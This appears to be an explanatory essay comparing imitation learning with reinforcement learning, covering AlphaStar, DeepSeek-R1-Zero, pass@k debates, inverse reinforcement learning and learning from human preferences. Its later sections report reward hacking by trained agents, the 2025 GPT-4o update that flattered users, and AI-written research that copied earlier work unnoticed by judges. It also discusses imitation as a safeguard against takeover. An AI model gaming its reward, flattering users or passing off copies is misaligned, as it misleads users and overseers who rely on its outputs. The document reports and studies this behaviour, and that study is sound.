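Starting trial and error from the imitator added only 84 points to the imitator's score. Continuing to push the agent to stay near human play added another 380, apparently because it kept the agent trying a range of strategies it would otherwise have dropped. The agent trained without human games scored 149 but might have done better with a longer run, so its score doesn't prove that such an agent could never learn *StarCraft II*.

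AlphaStar's final agent played in some ways unlike a very good person. Diego Schwimer, a professional player, said its unusual games made him wonder how much of *StarCraft* the professionals had really explored. Another professional, Dario Wünsch, was impressed but thought a human could in theory reach the same level. Imitation seems to have helped AlphaStar most by bringing it to situations from which it could explore successfully.

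### Robots that practise after demonstrations

A robot can't play millions of games against itself. Gao and colleagues note that each real attempt uses time, energy and equipment, and often needs a person to supervise or put things back afterwards. Developers therefore usually begin with demonstrations and add a limited amount of practice.

The American company Physical Intelligence combined imitation with trial and error in π*0.6, a vision-language-action model from November 2025. The robot first learns from demonstrations and then attempts the task itself, while a person takes over by remote control when it goes wrong. A second network estimates how far each attempt is from success. Training uses this estimate to label each action as better or worse than expected, and the robot then runs with the label set to "better". The tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso.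 On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

Some of these gains come from the person's corrections, which are further demonstrations, much as in DAgger, rather than from trial and error. The result is good evidence that practice with corrections improves a robot that has learned from demonstrations, but weaker evidence about what reward contributes by itself.

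### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained without the usual demonstrations of how to reason. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which had learned only to continue text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reduced need for supervised data as one advantage of this approach. DeepSeek's own paper adds that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explores, a reason closer to Silver and Sutton's argument.

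The model wrote answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and a program checked them. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) explains that an answer could receive one reward for being correct and another for having the right format. The reasoning before the answer received no reward, so the model could reason in any way that led to correct answers.

The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples a group of answers to each problem and compares them. Answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the score

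$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about $-0.58$. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

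According to DeepSeek, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during reinforcement learning. The model began to check its own work and reconsider its approach, although no one had given it examples of this during that stage. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek trained the main R1 model on a few thousand worked examples before reinforcement learning, mostly to make its output more readable.

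R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves. R1-Zero instead began with a base model that had already imitated an enormous amount of human writing, including many examples of people checking their work. DeepSeek removed only a later, much smaller stage of imitation.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

R1-Zero's success started a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Researchers investigate this by letting a model attempt each problem many times. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

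$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first 30 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent of the time, so its pass@1 is 16 per cent. With 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both, so its pass@256 is over 99 per cent. After training, it solves the first problem 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen to 45 per cent, but its pass@256 has dropped to 50 per cent.

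Across several algorithms, model families and kinds of task, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt. When both had many attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more problems. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce.

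A team at NVIDIA reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual on tasks that included logic puzzles, mathematics and code. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given, and it improved most on tasks where the base model had been weak.

The two findings are compatible. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces, so a short run on hard problems mostly makes the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. But over a long run, what the model learns from easier problems changes the answers it tries on harder ones, and it may solve some of those for the first time.

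Pass@256 is an imperfect measure of ability because it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23 per cent chance of getting a problem right at least once in 256 attempts.

### Why rare solutions can disappear

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) examines how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the kind of training used for R1-Zero, can make a model lose solutions that the base model sometimes found. With groups of eight answers, a problem that the model solves 1 per cent of the time yields no correct answer in 92 per cent of groups. These groups reinforce neither the wrong answers nor the right one. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same weights and make the model's answers less varied. The rare solution may become too unlikely to appear before training has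 rewarded it often enough.

The loss comes from small samples. If training covered all possible answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model, it would raise the probability of every correct one, however rare.

Zhou tests a simple remedy. Before training on a problem, the base model attempts it eight times. If it fails every time, the usual update gives way to a penalty for moving away from the base model's answers to that problem. The following scores are percentages for a 7-billion-parameter model on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, with the two trained versions averaged over three runs:

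| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 22.4 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 25.1 | 36.8 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
| After reinforcement learning with the remedy | 29.0 | 42.9 | 58.0 | 67.9 | 73.0 |

At 256 attempts, ordinary training lost 0.8 points, hardly more than the typical variation between runs (0.7). Zhou reports a much larger loss, 39 points, on problems that the base model solves less than 10 per cent of the time but has a fair chance of solving in 256 attempts. However, Zhou counts an average of 654 such problems that the trained model could no longer solve, but only 201 lost problems of all kinds, so at least one count is wrong unless they come from different sets of problems. The overall scores are better evidence, and they suggest that ordinary training made little difference to performance at 256 attempts.

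Zhou's remedy preserves solutions that the base model already has and isn't meant to find new ones. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, try to extend the range of problems a model can solve, using a little imitation. They repeat three steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, which shows how hard each one is for it.
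2. A teacher writes solutions to 20 problems, half of them ones that the model only just solves and half ones just out of its reach. The model copies these solutions.
3. The model practises by reinforcement learning on a range of problems suited to its current level.

In a study of five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 after three rounds of curriculum training was 9.8 points above that of the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed a problem in all 256 attempts. They also failed about 38 cases that the base models had solved, which left 350 unsolved in total.

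Ordinary reinforcement learning did not always shrink the range of problems a model could solve. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2024 from 23.3 to 36.7 per cent but lowered a Llama model's from 53.3 to 36.7 per cent. Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so these changes amount to four or five problems.

In the study, a small DeepSeek model scored 0 per cent on AIME 2024 with one attempt and only 16.7 per cent with 256, although DeepSeek had reported 86 per cent with one attempt for the same model. Something in the test settings, perhaps a tight limit on the length of answers, must have lowered its scores. The base models may therefore have already been able to solve some of the problems that the study counts as newly solved. Reward alone also can't explain the gain, because the models learned partly from the teacher's solutions. Cai and colleagues chose this design because a model can't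 learn from reward when all its attempts at a problem fail, whereas even a few demonstrations can get it started.

### A few decisions

Another way to find out what reinforcement learning adds is to give the base model parts of it, as *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did with a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent.

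They first tested whether the trained model merely chooses its most probable answers more consistently. Lowering the temperature does this one token at a time. The researchers used a stronger method, *power sampling*, which raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and so favours answers that were already likely. On an easier benchmark, MATH-500, this raised accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent for reinforcement learning. On AIME it brought no consistent gain. Reinforcement learning had therefore done more than make the base model's likely answers more likely, at least under the same limit on answer length.

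The researchers then ran both models side by side. The base model wrote the answer, but they used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4 per cent of positions, recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain in pass@1. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, was enough to recover 35 per cent of the gain. When they used the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement instead, accuracy was 14.7 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent with the trained model's tokens.

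The combined system also kept more variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4 per cent. The combined system is a way of studying the models and does not save computation, because both have to run at every step.

So the base model could carry out nearly all the steps of a successful solution but often took a wrong turn at a few important points. The inserted tokens were few but had a large effect, because the base model continued from a different text after each one, and its answers became almost twice as long. This makes the distinction between "new abilities" and "old abilities made reliable" look less clear-cut, since a solution may consist of familiar steps and still be one that the base model would hardly ever have written.

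### Does imitation memorise?

A related dispute concerns how well models handle problems unlike those in training. Its slogan is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and RL for reinforcement learning. One of their tests was a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained by reinforcement learning adapted to the new rule much better than those trained to copy solutions.

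*PivotRL* (2026) makes an unusually close comparison, because both methods start from the same model and the same demonstrations. The demonstrations show a language model using tools over many turns. Supervised fine-tuning copies each turn. PivotRL instead puts the model in the middle of a demonstration, lets it try several next actions, and rewards any that a checker accepts, whether or not they match the demonstrated one. It trains only on turns where some attempts succeed and others fail. Each of the following scores, in per cent, comes from a model trained for that kind of task:

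| Task | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer conversations with tools (τ²-Bench) | 44.4 | 58.4 | 63.8 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 19.1 | 37.4 | 32.7 |
| Using a command line (Terminal-Bench) | 5.4 | 13.8 | 20.0 |
| Finding facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 11.3 |

PivotRL did better than supervised fine-tuning on three tasks and worse at fixing software. The two methods differed more in their effect on other abilities. Averaged over eight benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, science and translation, PivotRL raised scores by 0.2 points, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 9.8. Most of that loss came from the command-line training, which cut the model's score on AIME 2025 from 86.0 to 21.6 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning usually lowered scores by much less than this.

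The advantage of practice over plain copying depended on the reward. When the researchers rewarded only an exact match with the demonstrated action and trained on turns of all kinds, the model scored 57.3 on the customer conversations, slightly below plain copying. Accepting other suitable actions raised the score to 59.7, and selecting turns with mixed results raised it to 63.8.

A simple formula shows why reward can disturb a model less than copying does. Suppose training maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the original policy $\pi_0$. The best policy then gives an action $a$ a probability proportional to

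$$\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where $r(a)$ is 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for others, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the acceptable actions have a combined probability of 20 per cent at first and $\beta=0.5$, they end up with about 65 per cent. Their probabilities relative to one another don't change, and neither do those of the unacceptable actions. Copying, by contrast, favours the demonstrated action even over others that are just as good. The formula describes an ideal result for one situation at a time, and real training only approximates it.

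NVIDIA used PivotRL in training its Nemotron-3-Super model. The model's score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 12.9 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 61.3 per cent after the reinforcement learning stage. That stage also included reinforcement learning for reasoning and chat, so the rise can't be attributed to PivotRL alone.

### How much data each method gets

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that many comparisons have been unfair to imitation. In a typical test, both methods use the same questions, but reinforcement learning trains the model on eight answers to each, while supervised fine-tuning trains it on one. The researchers train models on mathematics and test them on other subjects as well.

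Fine-tuning on one correct answer per question matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but did worse elsewhere. The researchers then fine-tuned on as many correct answers to each question as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000 in all, and most of the difference disappeared. Adding about 98,000 answers with wrong results, to match the total number from reinforcement learning, let fine-tuning do as well. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers helped because many of them contain correct intermediate steps.

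Larger datasets also contained more of the uncommon solution methods. The researchers had another model label the methods in each answer and found 138, most of them rare. A dataset with a single answer per question missed many of them. Models trained on more data used the uncommon methods more often on other subjects and solved more questions with them.

Copying answers from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning from the same starting point worked better than copying answers from Qwen3-14B, a larger model. This resembles the earlier findings about teachers close to the student. With the full amount of data, the best mixture took 90 per cent of its answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10 per cent from Qwen3-14B. Fine-tuning on this mixture generalised better than reinforcement learning did.

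Some of the scores outside mathematics may reflect the format of answers more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, random guessing would score about 10 per cent. The base model scored 9.2 per cent, and a model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1 per cent. Wrong choices alone would not explain a score that far below chance, but the model may have failed to give many of its answers in a form the test could read.

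The study is good evidence that copying doesn't inevitably lead to memorisation. Supervised fine-tuning can generalise well with enough varied examples close to the model's own way of writing. But the study doesn't show that copying can replace trial and error, because most of the examples came from trial and error. In the best experiment, the supervisor was a model that had found its solutions through reward.

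### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics provides the strongest examples of systems that began with imitation and went beyond what people had demonstrated. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is *NP-hard*, meaning no fast algorithm can do it unless a large class of other hard problems also has fast algorithms. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

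Later that month, Anthropic announced an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how much time computers need to solve a certain kind of logic problem. According to the company, an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

These results show that a system that begins by imitating human text, as language models do, can produce mathematics that people haven't. They don't show that imitation was enough, because OpenAI has said publicly since 2024 that it trains its reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning after they have learned from text. We can't tell from that general description, or from the proof itself, how much each stage contributed to the proof. A direct test would be to take a version of the same model trained without reinforcement learning and give it the same computing time and proof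 checker.

Such a model might succeed if it had a small chance on each attempt. With one chance in a million, ten million attempts would almost certainly produce a proof, and the checker would pick it out. But suppose a long proof depends on 40 unusual choices, and a pure imitator makes each of them correctly 10 per cent of the time. Its chance of making all 40 is $10^{-40}$, and no realistic number of attempts would be enough. If reinforcement learning raised the probability of each choice to 80 per cent, the chance would be about one in 7,500, so the trained model could find the proof without making any choice that the imitator couldn't make.

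## Inferring or judging the goal instead of copying the actions

A proof checker can supply a reward for mathematics, but no program can yet reliably detect whether somebody has cleaned a kitchen well. People can still supply a reward without writing a reward function. An algorithm can infer what they want from their demonstrations, or people can judge the agent's attempts.

### From demonstrations to a reward

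Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it:

1. The supervisor demonstrates the task.
2. The algorithm looks for a reward under which her behaviour does at least as well as the alternatives. To test a candidate reward, it usually has to work out how an agent pursuing that reward would behave.
3. The agent learns by reinforcement learning to maximise the reward that the algorithm chose.

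In step 3 the agent may use any action that earns reward, including ones the supervisor never took. If the inferred reward is 1 for every clean cup, the robot may soak a dozen at once.

The difficulty is that step 2 has many answers. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the whole set of rewards that fit a given policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Take the driver who always goes to work by route A. If we assume that she chooses the best route, any reward fits as long as neither B nor C is worth more than A:

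| Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Fits the recordings? | Best route if A is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | Yes | B |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | Yes | C |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Either |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | No | B |

The reward that is zero everywhere fits because it makes every route equally good, but it also gives the agent no reason to do anything in particular. The first two rewards lead to the same choice until roadworks close route A, and then they lead to opposite choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that even perfect information about the best behaviour does not identify the reward.

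The last row matters most for undemonstrated reward. In the original example, either B or C really was worth 2, but assuming that the driver chooses well rules this out before the search begins. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) calls this a critical flaw of earlier methods. A reward chosen to make the demonstrations look nearly perfect gives the agent little incentive to outperform them.

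A common way to narrow the choice is to assume that the supervisor makes mistakes, taking each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Suppose the driver takes route A on 90 days out of 100 and routes B and C on 5 each. Then A must be worth $\ln(0.90/0.05)\approx 2.9$ more than either of the others. The zero reward no longer fits, since under it she would take each route a third of the time. But if she avoids B only because nobody has told her how good it is, the method wrongly assigns B a low value.

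Some ambiguity remains even then. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each situation, and let $x'$ be the situation that follows $x$. The reward

$$\tilde r(x,a)=r(x,a)-\Phi(x)+\mathbb E\big[\Phi(x')\big]$$

explains the supervisor's behaviour just as well as $r$ does. If $\Phi$ is 5 while the robot holds a cup and 0 otherwise, the robot gains 5 when it picks a cup up and loses 5 when it puts it down. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove that such a change, called *reward shaping*, never alters the difference in total reward between two policies. An agent can therefore learn from $\tilde r$ without anyone knowing $r$. They also show that the logarithm of the supervisor's action probabilities is itself a shaped version of her reward, so a cloned policy can provide a first guess at the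 reward for adversarial imitation.

This equivalence holds only while actions have the same consequences. In a different kitchen, $r$ and $\tilde r$ may lead to different behaviour, so watching the supervisor in several kitchens gives information about which reward is hers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that, if she makes mistakes in the regular way, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can identify her reward up to a constant.

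A very skilled supervisor can reveal little about her goal. Imagine one who stacks blocks in 3 seconds and whose towers never fall. Suppose she values a standing tower at 1 and subtracts $c$ for every second it takes. Her behaviour fits any positive $c$, since nobody could be faster or more reliable. The robot has to choose between a hasty method, which takes 10 seconds and works 90 per cent of the time, and a careful one, which takes 60 seconds and always works. The careful method is better if $c=0.001$, by 0.94 to 0.89, but the hasty one is better if $c=0.01$, by 0.80 to 0.40. We would learn more about $c$ by giving her uneven blocks that force her to choose between speed and stability, or by asking her. Demonstrations chosen to teach, of the kind Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied, could also help.

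### Matching the supervisor's averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to use inferred rewards without having to find the right one. They describe each situation by a list of *features*, $\phi(x)$, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit another. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, $w\cdot\phi(x)$, with unknown weights $w$. A policy's average features are

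$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb E^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\phi(x_t)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes later steps count for less. The policy's expected total reward is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If the agent's average features lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the supervisor's, its reward differs from hers by at most $\epsilon$, for any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Gammelli and colleagues explain that matching the features therefore removes the need to recover the true weights.

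The algorithm builds up a list of policies:

1. Start with a random policy and measure its average features.
2. Find the weights under which the supervisor beats every policy on the list by the widest margin.
3. If the margin is at most $\epsilon$, stop. Otherwise train a new policy to maximise the reward with these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

At the end, the agent can mix the policies by picking one at random at the start of each attempt, with probabilities that bring its average features close to the supervisor's.

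Abbeel and Ng tested this in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned a recognisable version of each. When the driver avoided collisions, the learner also avoided them almost perfectly. When the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the driver and 0.133 for the learner.

Equal averages also mean that the agent does no better than its supervisor. Suppose she cleans 30 cups an hour and breaks one. A robot with the same averages earns the same reward as she does, whatever the weights are, a result that *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also derives. Suppose the robot then finds a policy that cleans 30 cups an hour and breaks none. The supervisor earns more than this policy only under weights that give broken cups a positive value, so the next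 round of training rewards the robot for breaking them.

For this reason, Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* calls the learned "reward" a classifier that separates the supervisor from the policies found so far. He concludes that the scheme never outperforms the expert and reproduces every quirk that a weighted sum of the features can detect.

That is true of the final mixture, but Abbeel and Ng describe their result as "comparable to or better than" the expert's, with some justification. If the mixture earns what the supervisor earns, at least one policy in it must earn as much or more. The algorithm can't tell which one, so Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer inspect the policies and choose, as they did in the driving tests. A designer who picks the policy under which the robot breaks nothing adds a judgement that the demonstrations did not contain.

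An agent can also be guaranteed to outperform its supervisor if its designers have a little outside knowledge, namely which features are good and which are bad. Brown and colleagues cite a 2008 proof of this by Syed and Schapire. For example, a robot that cleans more cups and breaks fewer than its supervisor does better under any weights that reward clean cups and penalize broken ones.

### Extrapolating from worse to better

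Another source of outside knowledge is a ranking. Brown and colleagues' method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), starts with several demonstrations that somebody has put in order from worst to best. None of them has to be good. A neural network learns to give each situation a reward, $\hat r(x)$, so that the better demonstration of any pair has the higher total. If $\hat J_i$ is the total for demonstration $i$, the network's probability that $j$ is better than $i$ is

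$$\frac{e^{\hat J_j}}{e^{\hat J_i}+e^{\hat J_j}},$$

and training maximises the probability of the actual ranking. Totals of 3 and 4, for example, give the better run a probability of 73 per cent. The zero reward gives every pair a probability of 50 per cent, so even one ranked pair counts against it.

If the supervisor washed 20, 30 and 40 cups an hour in three demonstrations, a reward of 1 per cup explains their ranking and implies that 90 would be better still. An agent that maximises this reward has a reason to try soaking. This assumes that whatever made the good demonstrations better than the bad ones remains an improvement beyond the best of them. If she also splashed more water in her faster runs, the network might learn to reward splashing instead.

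The main test used eight Atari games. The demonstrations were 12 runs by partly trained game-playing programs. The network compared thousands of short clips from these runs, with the score hidden. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, scoring 221 against 32 in *Breakout* and 32,346 against 800 in *Q\*bert*. In *Hero* it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. These figures are for the best of three training runs, and some of the demonstrations were easy to beat.

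An agent could succeed in a game even when its learned reward was wrong. In *Q\*bert* the learned reward matched the true score poorly, yet the agent found a repeatable trick for making an enemy jump off the edge of the board. Nobody had demonstrated the trick, so it counts as undemonstrated reward, but the agent seems to have found it partly by luck. With recordings of novice human players, T-REX clearly beat the best of them in three games out of five. When online workers supplied the rankings, 63 to 88 per cent of their comparisons were right, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrations in five of the eight games.

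### When the controls limit the supervisor

Sometimes the supervisor knows the best way to do a task but can't demonstrate it with her equipment. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) study a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The joystick moves the arm along only one axis at a time, so she has to move it across, then forward, then down, although the arm could make all three movements at once.

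The method assumes that the demonstrations show the right goal but not necessarily the best way to reach it. A network learns to estimate how close each situation is to the goal. A demonstrated situation $k$ steps before the end gets the value $\delta^{k}$, where $\delta$ is a constant below 1, and the agent's reward for each step is the increase in this value. The reward doesn't depend on which action the agent took.

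An earlier version of this idea gave values near zero to everything outside the demonstrations, which discouraged the agent from leaving the demonstrated path. Li and colleagues fill in the missing values from the agent's own attempts. For example, a supervisor might cross a grid by walking 10 squares right and 10 down, while the agent can also move diagonally and finish in 10 steps. With $\delta=0.9$, the start has a value of $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$ and the goal has a value of 1. When the agent crosses the grid diagonally, the method recognises the start and goal and spreads the progress evenly between them, so the midpoint gets $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. The diagonal now earns as much progress as the supervisor's route, but sooner, so the usual discounting of later rewards favours it.

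To decide which situations it can recognise, the method runs the network several times with random parts switched off and checks whether the estimates agree. It was the only method tested that found the diagonal in a grid like this one.

On a real arm that had to pick up an object, the behaviour-cloned policy took 100 seconds and the new method took 12. The paper calls this ten times faster, though the figures give a little over eight. The new method's agent had first practised in simulation. In a simulated maze where the supervisor could accelerate only gently, it always reached the goal and always used accelerations beyond the supervisor's limit. Another imitator also always used such accelerations but succeeded in only 51 per cent of attempts, so being free to act differently from the supervisor was not enough without a useful reward.

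The block-stacking robot would benefit from this approach, because a slow demonstration ends in the same stack as a quick one. But a reward for progress doesn't account for the supervisor's reasons for choosing her route. If she steered the arm around a wine glass to avoid knocking it over, the robot may find a quicker path through the glass. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs a clear goal state, which tasks such as keeping a conversation interesting do not have.

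### Judging what the agent does

All these methods need someone to perform the task at least partly, but people can also recognise good behaviour that they couldn't produce. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by asking people which of two clips looked more like a backflip. This comparison is easy, whereas demonstrating a backflip by controlling each of the robot's joints would be hard for anyone.

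Three processes run at the same time. The agent practises maximising a learned reward. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. The third process trains the reward network to fit all the choices so far, using the same formula as T-REX, and assumes that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. The agent can practise for many hours on a reward that takes little human time to teach.

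The robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and flip again from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the researchers' time. On eight standard robot tasks, 700 human comparisons gave results close to those of reinforcement learning with the true reward. Atari games were harder. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

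Comparisons can help an agent find reward that nobody demonstrated because a judge can compare anything the agent tries. The judge can prefer a clumsy half-turn to a fall, and later a full flip to a half-turn, without knowing how the robot should move its joints, though the agent still has to produce the half-turn first. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states the underlying assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. It contrasts this with demonstrations, which require the supervisor to already know nearly the best behaviour and so rarely lead to performance far above human level.

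The assumption fails for some tasks. If the agent answers a difficult question with "yes", a judge who doesn't know the answer has to solve the problem herself. Leike and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation as well, because checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one. The judge also needs to know the relevant consequences, unlike the judge who had never driven routes B and C.

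### Agents that exploit the reward

A learned reward is only an estimate, and reinforcement learning looks for any behaviour that scores highly under it, even if the high score is a mistake. This is called *reward hacking*. In one of Christiano and colleagues' tests, a program with access to the true score compared the clips in place of a person, and all the clips came from the beginning of training. The network that played *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward network had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. Further comparisons during training can correct this, because they include the strange behaviour once it appears.

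More comparisons do not help if people approve of the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's early view was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

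Researchers have not solved the problem since. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tests language models in simple grid worlds, finds that reinforcement learning does not correct such failures. It argues that these failures come from optimising an imperfect substitute for what people want, rather than from particular training choices.

It is harder to say how often this happens. On the same tool-using tasks in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws 0.6 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, did so 13.9 per cent of the time. The benchmark's paper calls this strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more hacking, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls it only suggestive because it covers a single family of models. The more cautious reading seems right.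 R1-Zero learned mainly from automatically checked answers, so the comparison suggests that replacing human judges with a program does not remove the problem. It doesn't measure how often current models exploit learned rewards.

### What the agent knows about its own work

Even a very careful judge may lack information that the agent has. In an example from Christiano, someone asks an agent for an original picture, and the agent slightly alters an existing one. The agent needs to know only that one picture, but the judge would have to compare the result with every picture the agent might have used to be sure it is original. A judge who is much cleverer than the agent could still give the copy full marks, and training would then encourage more copying. The judge needs to know at least as much as the agent about this particular picture, and the agent has an advantage because it made the picture.

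In a 2024 study, experts rated research proposals by language models as more novel than proposals by people. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 24 per cent closely paraphrased or borrowed heavily from earlier work without credit, and the original authors confirmed this. The share was 36 per cent when cases where those authors couldn't be reached were included. The confirmed cases included two of the four examples published in the 2024 study. Automatic plagiarism checks had missed the worst cases.

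This is good evidence that capable judges overlook copying when they aren't looking for it. Gupta and Pruthi included no human proposals for comparison, so their study doesn't show that models copy more than people do. Most of the documents came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and current models have produced mathematics that was certainly new. No one had trained the models on these judges' ratings, so the study shows only that such training could lead to reward hacking.

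One remedy is to give the judge more information about how the agent worked. If the agent copied a picture it looked up while drawing, a record of what it viewed would reveal the copying. This fails if the agent memorised the picture during training, because the picture is then stored in its weights and doesn't appear in the record. Developers could train the agent to point out similarities between its work and its training data, but this conflicts with training it to score well, because an honest list may lower its score.

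Imitation learning has the same difficulty. Suppose a discriminator compares the agent's pictures with those of a supervisor who always draws something original. It has to detect that the agent's pictures are copies, which is as hard for it as for the human judge. Designers can't make this easier by giving the discriminator a record of how each picture was made, because the record would reveal at once which pictures were the agent's.

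## Safety: what staying with demonstrated behaviour protects against

A robot that learns to wash cups by copying its supervisor won't discover that it can soak a dozen at once, or that it can fool a stain detector by turning the dirty side of a cup to the wall. This limit is an advantage if the harm from a bad discovery would outweigh the benefit from a good one.

An agent that copies the supervisor exactly causes any given disaster only as often as the supervisor would, even if that is once in a million attempts. Nobody has to list the possible disasters in advance. In *Against mimicry* on Arbital, Christiano counts this as the main attraction of a "copycat" system. A person who would never plan to take over the world can be confident that her copy won't either.

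### Would a system that imitates people be safe?

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies this argument to the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation of any person. Training pushes an imitator towards behaviour indistinguishable from a person's, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain carefully how training would fail to produce such behaviour. Cohen and Hutter consider agents that plan over the long term to maximise reward a serious danger, and suggest that regulators treat them differently from imitators.

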